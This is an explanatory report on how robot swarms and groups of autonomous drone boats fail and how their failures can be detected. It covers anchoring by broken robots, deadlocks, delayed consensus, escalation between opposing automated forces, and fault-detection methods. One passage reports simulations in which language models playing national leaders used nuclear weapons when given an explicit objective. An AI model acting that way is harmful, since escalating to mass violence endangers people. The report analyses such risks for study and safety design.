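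The researchers used failure mode and effect analysis, a standard engineering method for listing the ways parts can fail and working out how each failure affects the whole system. They considered failures of the motors, the radio, the collision-avoidance sensors, the beacon sensor, the control system and the entire robot. They then judged how each would affect five behaviours: staying together, maintaining the radio network, moving to the beacon, avoiding obstacles and surrounding the beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects.

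In all six serious combinations, a robot that could no longer travel but still had a working radio stayed in the network and anchored the swarm. Three involved a motor failure, and three involved a control failure that left the robot stationary or turning on the spot. A robot that lost all power did the least harm, because it dropped out of the network and the others drove around it.

This analysis was qualitative and assumed that only a few robots failed, which the researchers conservatively put at under 5% of the swarm. In some of their simulations, the swarm pulled free of the anchor. Bjerknes and Winfield later took measurements with real robots in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, inducing failures in a swarm of ten e-pucks, which are small wheeled laboratory robots.

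The e-puck robots had to move as a group to an infrared beacon. Each robot steered away from neighbours that came too close. If a robot had not done this for 2.5 seconds, it turned towards its estimate of the centre of the group. Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light reached it, but not which direction the light came from. Robots in the light kept slightly more distance from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others, and this difference moved the group towards the beacon. A single robot could not find the beacon, and in the experiments the effect required at least five robots.

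Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the rest of the group took to get clear of a failed robot, with ten runs for each condition. They called this "self-repair", although the group leaves the failed robot behind rather than fixing it. Leaving one dead robot took 387 seconds on average, compared with 328 seconds for an imaginary failure that didn't slow the group. Times varied so much between runs that this 59-second gap could easily be chance. When a robot's motors failed but its infrared signals continued, the average rose to 879 seconds, more than double the time for a dead robot, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

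The difference between dead robots and robots that had lost only their motors was greater when two failed at once. The group always escaped from two dead robots, taking 453 seconds on average. When two robots lost only their motors, the group broke down completely in four of the ten runs, and in the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones. The failed robots were still emitting the signal the others used to stay together, so healthy robots nearby kept turning towards them.

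A broken robot can have this effect without transmitting anything. *Bugs with Features* (Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka, 2025) simulates robots that follow one another by camera. A moving robot has difficulty telling its neighbours' motion from its own in the camera image, so it may not detect that a neighbour has stopped. In such a swarm even a completely dead robot can become an anchor, and the paper reports that a small proportion of robots that cannot keep up can destroy the group's order. The harm therefore depends on whether the other robots still treat the broken one as a working member. In the e-puck swarm, a robot that lost power also stopped signalling, so the others no longer treated it as working.

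A damaged boat would not stop others that are searching separate lanes, because they have no rule to stay close together. But partial damage could still leave a lane unsearched. If boat B's engine fails while its software keeps transmitting that B is searching its lane, A and C stay out of that lane. Designers could avoid this by making B's status message depend on its measured progress through the water.

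### Why a larger swarm can do worse

Each added robot is a spare, but it is also another possible anchor. Winfield and Nembrini expressed this trade-off in a formula for the reliability R of a swarm of N robots:

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

Here p₁ is the probability that a robot loses only its motors, and p₆ is the probability that it dies completely. The first term is the probability that no robot becomes an anchor, and the second subtracts the probability that every robot is dead. With p₁ at 0.001 and p₆ at 0.1, reliability peaks at between three and four robots, then falls to about 97% for 30 robots and 90% for 100. The formula is crude because it holds only if one anchor always ruins the swarm and one working robot is enough to do the job. Winfield and Nembrini warned against taking the optimum literally.

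Bjerknes and Winfield built a more realistic model from their measurements. They began by treating the ten e-pucks as a 5-out-of-10 system. They had no systematic failure data for the e-pucks, so they used a mean time between failures of eight hours, from a two-year study of 13 other robots. In this simple model, the swarm's reliability began to drop rapidly after about 100 minutes, when it would have travelled only about 12 metres. Adding robots would improve the modelled reliability, but the model ignores the time that the swarm loses to each anchor.

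The time a swarm of this kind needs to get clear of a failed robot grows with the number of robots, N. The swarm's speed falls in proportion to 1/√N, while its diameter grows in proportion to √N. On average, the swarm has to travel half its diameter to get clear, so dividing the distance by the speed gives a time proportional to N. Ten robots needed 879 seconds, so in the model the time is 87.9 seconds multiplied by N.

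Bjerknes and Winfield then assumed that the swarm could recover as long as no more than 10% of its robots failed while it was getting clear. For 40 robots, getting clear takes about 59 minutes. With a mean time between failures of eight hours, each robot has an 11.5% chance of failing in that period, so an average of 4.6 robots would fail, but the swarm can tolerate only four failures. Its reliability is about 0.5, compared with about 0.9 for 20 robots. Tripling the mean time between failures to 24 hours raises the swarm size that still achieves a reliability of 0.9 from 20 robots to 70.

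The figure of 0.5 is much less certain than the trend. No one tested 40 robots, and the 10% limit was a cautious guess based on trials with ten. In the model, every failure is also the anchoring kind, although the same trials showed that the swarm could leave behind two dead robots out of ten without permanent damage. A realistic mixture of failures would probably give a better result. Larger swarms recover more slowly because of how this swarm moves, and other designs may not have the same problem.

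Bjerknes and Winfield limit their argument to what they call team work, in which the result depends on robots interacting. In parallel work, one robot could finish the task alone, and others only speed it up. A harbour search is closer to parallel work, so spare boats should help more there than spare e-puck robots did in Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm. A formation that has to move together, or a chain of boats relaying messages, is closer to team work. Bjerknes and Winfield also note that a single counterexample refutes the general claim that swarms are robust and scalable.

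Adding units can make a group coordinate less well even when nothing breaks. In simulations by Shefi and colleagues, larger swarms of healthy robots took longer to settle on a common heading and ended up less well aligned than smaller ones. The robots had perfect sensing, so camera errors did not cause the difference.

### Groups that kept working after losing members

More recent experiments look more encouraging. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a control method called PhySwarm. A neural network uses local observations to set how strongly each robot follows cues such as a target or an obstacle, how strongly it moves away from crowded areas, and how readily it switches roles. No task belongs permanently to one robot, so when some drop out, the others can spread into the gap or take over their roles.

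The researchers removed robots during three simulated tasks and used the same trained controller throughout, without special recovery rules. In a foraging task, the remaining robots kept carrying food to the nest, but more slowly. In a task that required passing through a narrow corridor, the formation became more distorted after the failures and then recovered. In a search-and-rescue task, robots had to form a communication chain between a base and a target. A measure of the network's connectivity, which would have been zero if the network had split, fell further when more robots failed but stayed above zero in all the conditions tested.

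These results are good evidence that a group can redistribute work when failed robots stop participating entirely. In the tests, a failed robot no longer contributed to movement, roles or the task, much like the dead e-puck that Bjerknes and Winfield found relatively harmless. Jin and colleagues do not describe testing a robot that lost its motors but continued to attract or mislead its neighbours, or a failure from a source that all the robots shared. Their findings are compatible with the earlier ones because the two studies broke robots in different ways. Jin and colleagues call their tests representative and do not claim a worst-case guarantee. They ran the three tasks on real e-pucks, but report the failure tests only from simulation.

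The same gap affects military claims such as the "self-healing" of the Perdix drones, which referred only to drones that had left the group. A navy could test the harder case, in which a failed unit stays in the group, by running the same search twice, first with one boat switched off completely and then with only its engine off, so that its radio and autonomy software keep running. If the second search went much worse, spare boats alone would not be enough.

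O'Keeffe simulated partial damage in swarms of up to 20 wheeled robots, with motors and sensors wearing out gradually on every robot while the swarm foraged. An added system detected worn robots, usually early enough to prevent them from breaking down in the field. With this system, the swarm still averaged between 70% and 97% of its performance in perfect conditions. The result is therefore evidence for fault detection and maintenance more than for redundancy.

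## How can units that work correctly fail together, and why do tests miss it?

A group can fail even when every member works as its designers intended, because harm can come from how the members interact. This can happen when rules conflict, when boats act on old messages, or when an opponent's machines react to the group. Spare boats and good maintenance do not help with these failures.

### Rules that conflict when combined

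In the harbour example, boats A and C kept giving way to each other and left a lane unsearched. Programmers call this a livelock, because both boats stayed busy without making progress. In a deadlock, every boat stops and waits for another to move.

A rule can work for every pair of boats and still produce a deadlock among three. At sea, when two powered vessels are on crossing courses, the one that has the other on its right gives way, so the rule always picks exactly one of the two. But if boats A, B and C head for the same point from three evenly spaced directions, each has one of the others on its right. A gives way to B, B to C and C to A, so all three stop while obeying the rule. Human crews would sort this out over the radio, but software can do so only if a designer has thought of the case.

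Ranking the boats by number would also break this circle, but only if every boat knows which others are present, and a passing fishing boat has no number. Each boat could instead wait a random time before trying again. If two boats each pick one of four waiting times, they pick the same one in a quarter of rounds, and the chance of five such clashes in a row is about 0.1%. With ten boats, a single boat has the shortest wait to itself in only about 19% of rounds, so the group would need about five rounds on average. A test with two boats would miss this delay and make the remedy look nearly perfect.

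Avoidance rules can also push a neighbour into danger. Suppose A, B and C travel side by side and must stay 50 metres apart. C, on the right, is 20 metres from a shoal, the minimum its rules allow. A fishing boat on the left forces A to move 30 metres to the right, and B moves 30 metres to restore its distance from A. B is now 40 metres from the shoal, but C needs a gap of 70 metres to meet both its rules. If C's software divides the shortfall equally, C ends up 35 metres from B and only 5 metres from the shoal. C was never near the fishing boat, and its log would record no fault. The drone boat under tow in June 2025 probably faced a similar conflict between its 80-metre rule and a shorter towline.

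Designers can rank the rules so that avoiding the shoal comes first. C then stays where it is, leaving B 50 metres from one neighbour and 20 from the other. The boats would do better to slow down and form a line, but a rule that only covers distances does not require this.

Some controllers add up competing demands instead of ranking them. In Jin and colleagues' PhySwarm controller, part of each robot's velocity is a weighted sum of influences such as attraction to a target and avoidance of obstacles. In any such sum, opposing influences can cancel out, so a robot may stop short of its target even though its calculations are correct. PhySwarm adjusts the weights as it runs, which may free a stuck robot but also makes it harder for a designer to predict which influence will prevail.

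### Agreement based on old messages

Boats that move together have to agree on values such as a common heading. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2006) define consensus as agreement on a quantity that depends on the state of all the members. A consensus algorithm is the rule by which each member exchanges information with its neighbours. The basic version is:

dxᵢ/dt = g × Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ), adding one term for each neighbour j of boat i

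Here xᵢ is the heading of boat i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast that heading changes. The gain, g, sets how strongly a boat responds to a difference between its heading and a neighbour's. With a gain of 1, a boat with one neighbour turns at 10 degrees per second when their headings differ by 10 degrees. Two boats heading 80 and 100 degrees turn towards each other's heading, slow their turns as the difference shrinks, and settle on 90.

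If the information is τ seconds old, the rule becomes:

dxᵢ/dt = g × Σ (xⱼ(t − τ) − xᵢ(t − τ))

The boats now respond to the difference that existed τ seconds ago. When they reach 90 degrees, they are still correcting an old difference, so they turn too far and swing back. The swings die out if the delay is short but grow if it is long, even though every boat is calculating correctly.

Olfati-Saber and Murray derived the limit in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004). With the gain included, the group settles on the average of its starting values if:

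τ < π / (2 × g × λₙ)

The term λₙ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, a table with one row and one column for each member. Each diagonal entry is the number of neighbours a member has. The other entries are −1 where two members share a link and 0 where they do not. For three boats that all communicate with one another, the first row is 2, −1, −1.

An eigenvalue describes how fast the group corrects a particular pattern of disagreement, such as a single boat off course or two halves of the group on different headings. The boats correct the pattern with the largest eigenvalue most strongly, and they are also most likely to overshoot when correcting it with old information. *Synchronization in complex networks* (2008) states the condition for a fixed, connected network of two-way links that all have the same delay.

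In a fully connected group, where every member communicates with every other, the largest eigenvalue equals the number of members. Suppose one boat out of 30 is 1 degree off the heading the others share. At unit gain, it turns towards their heading at 29 degrees per second, because it adds up corrections from 29 neighbours. Each of the others turns towards its heading at 1 degree per second, so the gap starts to close at 30 degrees per second. The delay limit is therefore π/60, or about 0.05 seconds. For five boats, it is π/10, or about 0.31 seconds.

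*Modeling and optimizing a distributed power network* (2013) notes that the group keeps oscillating at exactly the limit. One full swing takes four times the delay, or about 0.2 seconds for 30 boats. The formula shows that the steering commands would no longer bring the boats into agreement, but it does not predict how a hull would move, because no real boat can swing its bow back and forth five times a second.

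A lower gain allows more delay in exact proportion. At a tenth of unit gain, the 30 boats can tolerate about 0.52 seconds, but they take ten times as long to agree. The effect of removing links depends on which links go:

| Network of 30 members at unit gain | Links | Largest eigenvalue | Delay limit | Time for the most persistent disagreement to shrink by 63%, with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
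| Fully connected | 435 | 30 | 0.05 s | 0.03 s |
| Star, with one hub linked to all the others | 29 | 30 | 0.05 s | 1 s |
| Ring, with each member linked to two others | 30 | 4 | 0.39 s | 23 s |

The star has only 29 links but tolerates no more delay than the fully connected group, because its hub still adds up 29 corrections. The ring tolerates more than seven times as much delay as the fully connected group but takes nearly 700 times as long to agree. As *Consensus dynamics and coherence in hierarchical small-world networks* (2023) explains, the speed of agreement depends on a different number, the second-smallest eigenvalue. A designer therefore can't judge how much delay a network tolerates from how quickly it agrees in good conditions.

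Large groups can tolerate only a short delay largely because each boat adds up its neighbours' corrections. If each boat averages them instead, 30 fully connected boats can tolerate a delay of about 1.5 seconds and five about 1.3, so group size hardly matters.

Another assumption is that a boat's information about itself is as old as its information about others. *The Most Exigent Eigenvalue* (2015) points out that almost all work on delayed consensus assumes this. In the simple model above, boats that compare their neighbours' old headings with their own current ones eventually agree at any fixed delay. But if the delay comes from a slow rudder, it affects the whole correction, including the part that depends on the boat's own heading, and the limit on delay applies again.

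Real networks also change as boats move. *Finding the Exact Delay Bound for Consensus of Linear Multi-Agent Systems* (2014) handles a group that switches among known networks by checking the eigenvalues of each one. Thirty boats could form 2⁴³⁵ different networks, far too many to check this way. However, if every link counts equally, as in the formula above, the largest eigenvalue cannot exceed the number of members. With 30 members, a delay below 0.05 seconds is therefore safe for any fixed, connected network at unit gain.

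Radio delays at sea are unlikely to be equal or constant. *Consensus and synchronization in discrete-time networks of multi-agents with stochastically switching topologies* (2009) analyses groups whose links and delays vary randomly, a case the 2004 formula does not cover. The formula is still useful as a warning that a control rule tuned with five boats can fail with 30. No public account of the Navy's 2025 tests describes growing swings of this kind.

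### When two automated forces react to each other

Designers can read all the rules of their own group, but when opposing forces both use automated groups, the result also depends on software that the other side keeps secret.

Suppose Blue's software sends 1.2 boats for every Red boat it detects, to keep a small advantage. If Red's software sends 0.8 boats for every Blue one, each full exchange multiplies the number of boats by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the numbers slowly fall. If Red sends 0.9 instead, the factor is 1.08, and the numbers double in nine exchanges. Blue's software is the same in both cases and would pass the same tests. No one on either side has decided to escalate, and Blue cannot calculate the factor without knowing Red's rule.

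In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) measures the danger of weapons that select and attack targets on their own by how much damage a system could do after it begins to go wrong and before a person can correct it. An opponent makes this danger worse. Competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, so neither side can foresee every interaction. Each also has a reason to act faster than the other, which leaves people less time to intervene. And if one side's system is predictable, the other can provoke it into harmful actions, which Scharre calls "behavioral hacking".

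His main analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, an automated program completed a large sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale, and prices fell rapidly.

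The cause of the crash remains disputed. In 2015 the Justice Department indicted a London trader for manipulating the market with trading algorithms, and a regulatory official called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance that contributed to the crash. Independent research points to several causes acting together. If manipulation was important, the crash supports Scharre's warning about exploiting predictable systems more than his warning about accidental interactions. He concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

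After the crash, regulators pursued measures such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too quickly. These limit the damage from sudden falls but don't prevent them, and they tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. War has no regulator that can halt both sides, so Scharre argues that armed forces must build their own fail-safes. He called the military equivalent of a flash crash a "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018).

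The analogy with trading fits some weapons better than others. A trade takes a fraction of a second, but two groups of boats that start five kilometres apart and head towards each other, each moving at 22 knots, need almost four minutes to meet. This gives people some time to act, if they understand what is happening. Missiles, jamming and cyberattacks leave much less time.

RAND, an American research institute, explored the problem with a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia, with China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other, all using many autonomous systems. Players could set how much autonomy their systems had, and they used these settings to signal resolve.

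The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, summarised the moves in December 2020. Japan and the United States held an exercise with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, but China only watched. China then followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties.

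RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but the foundation's summary shows misunderstanding more clearly than speed. The American side could not tell what the one-ship blockade meant, and the players seemed to find uncrewed targets easier to attack. The decision to sink a crewed submarine doesn't look like one a machine made within seconds.

The foundation also reports that RAND inferred from the game that escalation was less likely when people made the decisions and most of the forces in harm's way were machines, and more likely when machines made the decisions and crews were exposed to attack. The game is weak evidence for how often either would happen, because its course depended on the players and it did not connect two real weapon programs. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games.

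Burgess Laird's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020) describes another possible failure. If one side reduces its attacks to show restraint or make room for negotiations, the other side's software, programmed to exploit every tactical opening, could respond by attacking harder. The software would be working as designed, but its designers would not have accounted for the political meaning of the reduced attacks.

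Critics object that such arguments depend too much on imagined cases. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American research organisation CNA, says that common fears about autonomy don't match the technology or overlook that armed forces use weapons as one part of a larger process. It rates the military risk from these concerns as low. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that arguments about instability generally make strong negative assumptions about the effects of uncertainty. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticises most writing on the subject for emphasising risks such as flash wars over the advantages AI might bring in bargaining between states.

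CNA's objection is strongest where a commander approves each attack, because that approval interrupts the exchange between machines. It is weaker where groups manoeuvre, jam or defend themselves without approval, since those actions can also provoke an opponent. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's university press, concedes that forecasts made without historical data may mistake projections for data, but argues that American defence planning has long relied on evidence-based prediction. This argument justifies studying the risk but does not show how likely it is.

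Opinions also differ on whether uncrewed forces make escalation less likely. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, reports the view that they do because they put fewer military personnel at risk, but argues the opposite. RAND's wargame illustrates both effects. Losing an uncrewed aircraft may create less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew, but an opponent may also be more willing to shoot it down.

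Recent experiments have mostly studied how language models behave when they play national leaders, rather than how working units fail together. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, both played by AI. When the players set their own agendas, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead gave that side the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

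This contrasts with a study by Kenneth Payne, which League and Dawson cite for finding tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. Payne's players chose from a menu of moves, whereas League and Dawson's could propose any move. League and Dawson ran each of their three versions only a few times, and they say they can't tell which difference mattered. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also warns that abstract games between language models offer limited insight into real escalation.

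The result matters for automated weapons mainly because it suggests that a stated objective can change how a system behaves in a crisis. It provides little evidence about how two groups of boats would behave when reacting to each other's movements. A more direct test would have two teams write the software for opposing groups without seeing each other's code, then run the groups against each other many times.

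### What tests leave out

Even without an opponent, a group of boats can behave in far more combinations than testers can try. Thirty boats form 30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435 pairs. If the boats are identical, testers don't need a separate trial for each pair, but they still have to account for what each boat is doing. Suppose each can be in one of five modes: searching, travelling, avoiding, idling or returning. Two identical boats have 15 combinations of modes, but 30 have 46,376, even before testers vary the boats' positions or the delays between them.

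Some failures also need more than two participants. In the crossing example, each pair of boats would pass a test, but all three together would deadlock. Thirty boats form 4,060 groups of three, whereas Swarm Forge's minimum of four aircraft forms six pairs and four groups of three.

Scharre also warns that parts that seem unrelated can affect each other. His example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where moisture from a leaking seal got into a separate system and caused it to shut off two vital cooling pumps. Testers usually check the connections they know about. They could examine the seal and the pumps separately without discovering that a leak in the seal could stop the pumps.

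Repeating a test provides less assurance than it might seem. If a group completes 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. The calculation looks for the rate p at which 300 successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

If a group completes about 300 trials without a coordination failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is no higher than about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, a group used 200 times would have an 87% chance of failing at least once. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, or more than eight years at one trial a day.

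These figures also assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred launches in calm water provide little evidence about performance in a crowded harbour with poor radio links. A change to the software weakens the earlier evidence, because the new version might behave differently. An opponent weakens it further by looking for conditions the testers did not try.

Simulation can test many more cases. A computer can run the crossing example from thousands of starting positions, vary the delay in each message and repeat any run that goes wrong. If 300,000 suitably random runs produce no failure, the same calculation puts the failure rate at no more than about 0.001%, but only in the simulator. A simulator that delivers every message instantly will never reproduce the growing swings that delay can cause, and one without towlines can't reproduce what a separation rule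 does to a boat under tow.

Physical tests are therefore still necessary to check whether the simulation leaves out something important. They are especially important for purely data-driven control policies, which robots learn from experience rather than from written rules. Jin and colleagues warn that such policies may work well in training but are not guaranteed to remain stable when the swarm's density or surroundings change. For example, a harbour entrance that forces boats close together could change both at once.

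Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system always has a certain property. One method, model checking, examines every state the model can reach. It could find the three-boat deadlock even if no one had anticipated it, provided the model included all three boats and their rule for giving way. It could also prove that ranking the boats by number removes the deadlock.

Checking every state is difficult because the number of states grows very quickly with the number of boats. If each of 30 distinguishable boats can be in any of five modes, there are 5³⁰ combinations, or about 9 × 10²⁰. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 30,000 years. Engineers can reduce the number by treating identical boats as interchangeable or by dividing the problem into smaller parts, but both methods may hide a difference that matters, such as one boat being trapped beside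 a shoal.

A mathematical proof can cover all the states without listing them. Olfati-Saber and Murray's condition holds for every possible set of starting values, which no number of trials could test. It applies only while its assumptions hold, so a group that relies on it has to keep the actual delays below the limit. If one link becomes slower than the others, the boats may still agree, but this proof no longer guarantees it.

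Neither simulation nor proof can reveal an opponent's secret rules, but designers can prove some properties that do not depend on those rules. For example, they could prove that Blue's software never commits more than five boats without a commander's approval, whatever Red does. This limit would interrupt automatic escalation without Red's cooperation, but if Red discovered it, Red could exploit it by sending a sixth boat.

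## How can a group detect that a member has failed?

Tests before a group goes to sea cannot rule out every failure, so the group also needs to detect failures while it works. A boat can check itself, or other boats can check it. *Resilient robot teams* (2022), a review of research on groups of robots, calls these endogenous and exogenous detection. It favours exogenous detection because that method uses data from the whole team.

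### What a boat and its neighbours can each detect

A boat's own software can read data that its neighbours cannot, such as engine temperature, power use and the throttle setting it ordered. In O'Keeffe's simulations of gradual wear, a robot with a worn motor first draws more power to keep up its speed and slows down only later. The robot can therefore detect wear from its power readings before a neighbour could see any change in its movement.

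Self-diagnosis fails when the fault affects the equipment that does the checking. If boat B's compass is off by twenty degrees, B steers until the compass shows the ordered heading, and its software finds no error. Boat A, tracking B by radar, can detect that B is leaving its lane.

| Fault | The boat's own checks | Its neighbours' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Engine overheating at full speed | Detect it | Miss it |
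| Compass twenty degrees off | Miss it without a second source of heading | Detect it if they track the boat's movement |
| Engine dead, radio working | Detect it if they include the boat's actual speed | Detect it if they track movement, but not if they only listen for a signal |
| Computer crashed | Miss it | Detect it when the signal stops |
| Weak transmitter | Miss it | Detect it only if the boats compare who receives whom |

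A boat needs its neighbours' help to detect a weak transmitter because it cannot measure how far its own signal carries. O'Keeffe's robots share which neighbours each can detect. If robot 1 detects robot 2 but robot 2 does not detect robot 1, robot 1's transmitter is probably weak, and the closer the two robots are, the worse the fault. Robot 2's receiver could also be to blame, but mismatches with several neighbours would point to robot 1.

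### Missing heartbeats

A heartbeat is a signal that a machine sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. The method's use in robot swarms dates back to 2009, when Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo published a version modelled on fireflies that flash in unison. Each robot flashes a light and shifts its timing towards that of its neighbours until the whole swarm flashes together. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* explains that when a robot fails to flash on time, a neighbour recognises the fault. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* reports that moving robots synchronised faster than stationary ones, and that denser swarms took longer to synchronise.

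Boats would more likely use radio messages, some of which get lost. Suppose each of 30 boats sends a heartbeat every second for ten hours, and the link randomly loses one in five. If five missing heartbeats in a row triggered an alarm, the group would have about 280 false alarms. Waiting for ten would bring the expected number below 0.1 and delay detection by only five seconds. Real losses come in bursts, for example when a headland blocks the signal, so designers would have to allow for longer gaps.

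A more serious weakness is that a robot can keep broadcasting after it has stopped moving. Shefi and colleagues point out that this fault may go undetected. In the e-puck experiments, a simple heartbeat would have detected the dead robots but missed those that had lost only their motors, which were more harmful.

### Comparing movement with a prediction

Neighbours can detect an immobile boat with a working radio by checking whether it moves as it should. In a method by Millard and colleagues, each robot observes a neighbour's position, simulates where the neighbour's control program would take it, and compares the result with where the neighbour goes. A large gap indicates a fault. Shefi and colleagues note that noise and collisions also make a healthy robot gradually diverge from its simulation, so the observer has to restart the simulation regularly from a fresh observation.

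A current would have the same effect at sea. If the simulation leaves out a current of 1 knot, its prediction is wrong by 31 metres after one minute and by about 310 metres after ten. A boat travelling at 12 knots covers about 370 metres in a minute. If the simulation restarts every minute, the current would not set off an alarm with a 50-metre limit, but a stopped engine would. Without restarts, the current alone would set off the alarm in less than two minutes.

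The observer also needs access to its neighbour's program and current orders. That may be difficult if the group's software comes from several companies, which might not share their code.

In 2000, Kaminka and Tambe proposed a method that compares robots' plans instead of their positions. Each robot works out which plan its neighbours seem to be following and looks for disagreements. This could reveal a coordination failure between two healthy boats following incompatible plans. But every robot would have to know all the plans in advance and recognise them from the others' movements, which Shefi and colleagues consider a limitation.

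### Looking for the odd one out

A group can also detect a failure without predictions, by looking for a member that behaves differently from the rest. O'Keeffe explains that it is hard to build a full model of normal behaviour when tasks and surroundings vary, but a swarm supplies fresh examples of normal behaviour as it works. If the swarm changes its behaviour, the standard of comparison changes too.

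Several researchers have modelled fault detectors on the immune system, which tolerates the body's own cells and responds faster to infections it has met before. Tarapore and others published one for groups of robots in 2015. *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) presented a general-purpose system that needs no central computer. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023) notes that the earlier detection methods, including those of Christensen, Millard and Tarapore, all react to sudden faults in individual robots.

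O'Keeffe's artificial antibody model also covers gradual wear. For motor faults, an "antibody" is a five-second recording of a robot's speed, turning rate and power use. Each robot keeps a collection of distinct recordings and gives each one a score, starting at zero. Every 50 seconds it compares the recordings with its own last 50 seconds of behaviour and with those of the other robots. In a swarm of ten, the score for a motor recording then changes by:

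S × (1 + 0.24 × L) − 0.3 × N − 1.2

S is how closely the recording matches the robot's own recent behaviour, L is its closest match in a shared library of known faults, and N is the sum of its matches with the other nine robots. A score above 1 raises an alarm, and the robot deletes any recording that scores below zero.

Suppose S is 2 and the library is empty. If all nine other robots match the recording at 0.5, N is 4.5 and the score falls by 0.55, so the robot deletes the recording as normal behaviour. If only one of them matches it, the score rises by 0.65 at each update and passes 1 at the second, which triggers the alarm. If only one matches but the library contains a similar fault, with L at 1, the score rises by 1.13 and the alarm comes at the first update, 50 seconds sooner.

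O'Keeffe tested the model on simulated TurtleBot3s, small two-wheeled robots that had to collect items and bring them to a base. A part's condition ran from 1 (perfect) to 0 (useless), and the aim was to detect a robot when any part fell to 0.75. In tests with one worn robot among ten and no library, the alarm was on for a median of 64% to 78% of the time the robot had a faulty motor. With a library the model built from its own earlier detections, this rose to between 82% and 86%. The alarms typically came late, at a condition of just under 0.6, but robots could still drive back to base until their condition fell to about 0.3.

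Sudden motor failures were easier to detect, and the model identified the loss of one or both motors throughout the tests, at every swarm size from two to ten. Without a library, it had difficulty detecting a complete sensor failure in swarms smaller than ten, because the faulty robot spent more time out of range of the others.

The median false-alarm rate in the tests with one worn robot was zero, measured as a share of the time that robots were healthy. But after two rounds of learning, the detector for sensor faults raised many brief false alarms at every swarm size, perhaps as many as its correct ones. The number of false alarms would matter more than their share of time to an operator who had to respond to each one.

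The 50-second cycle would be slow for drone boats, since a boat at 22 knots covers more than 550 metres between updates. Waiting also hid motor wear in one version of the task, where robots often had to stand still. Similarly, a boat that holds its position for hours could have a failing engine that no one detects until it has to move.

### Faults that come and go

An intermittent fault appears, disappears and may return. For example, a boat's satellite position might jump whenever the boat passes close to a tall ship. By the time its neighbours check, the boat may be working again, but the false position has already spread through the group.

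*Proactive–reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect intermittent faults, tested in simulated formations where other robots relay position information from a leader to the followers. Most followers receive it from two "parents" closer to the leader, and each follower also sets up backup routes to the leader before any fault occurs. The follower then compares a batch of readings from a parent with batches from the backup routes, using a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better the data fit a fault than no fault. If at least half the comparisons indicate a fault, the follower switches to a backup route. It switches back once the readings have settled, and a timer prevents it from switching too often.

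The researchers injected position errors into a formation of 20 robots and ran each setting 20 times. With one faulty parent, the method detected about 22% of the errors when the chance of an error was 1%, and about 90% when it was 50%. Errors were easier to detect with two faulty parents, and the detection rate passed 90% by the time the chance of an error reached 30%.

False alarms were most common when faults were rare. With one faulty parent and very little radio noise, the false-alarm rate was 33% at a 1% chance of error and fell below 10% only once that chance reached about 35%. Oğuz and colleagues' description of the method as accurate with few false alarms therefore applies only to frequent faults on fairly clean links. A central detector, in which the leader collected all the readings, was 10 to 30 percentage points more accurate when faults were very rare or noise was heavy.

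Even imperfect detection helped a simulated swarm of 200 robots stay in formation. With a 10% chance of error each second, an unprotected formation broke up within 25 seconds, while nearly all the protected robots kept their places. When the chance was raised to 35% for 20 seconds, about half the protected robots had lost the formation by the end of that period, and more than 30 were still in it at the end of the 100-second run.

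### Detection by camera alone

Radio jamming would disable heartbeats and backup routes, but not the method that Shefi and colleagues developed for robots that only have cameras. Each robot alternates between stopping for about 0.6 seconds and driving for one to two seconds, because any movement in its camera image while it is stopped should come from its neighbours rather than from its own motion. The robot marks a neighbour as suspect if it detects no movement from that neighbour for as long as the neighbour is visible during the stop.

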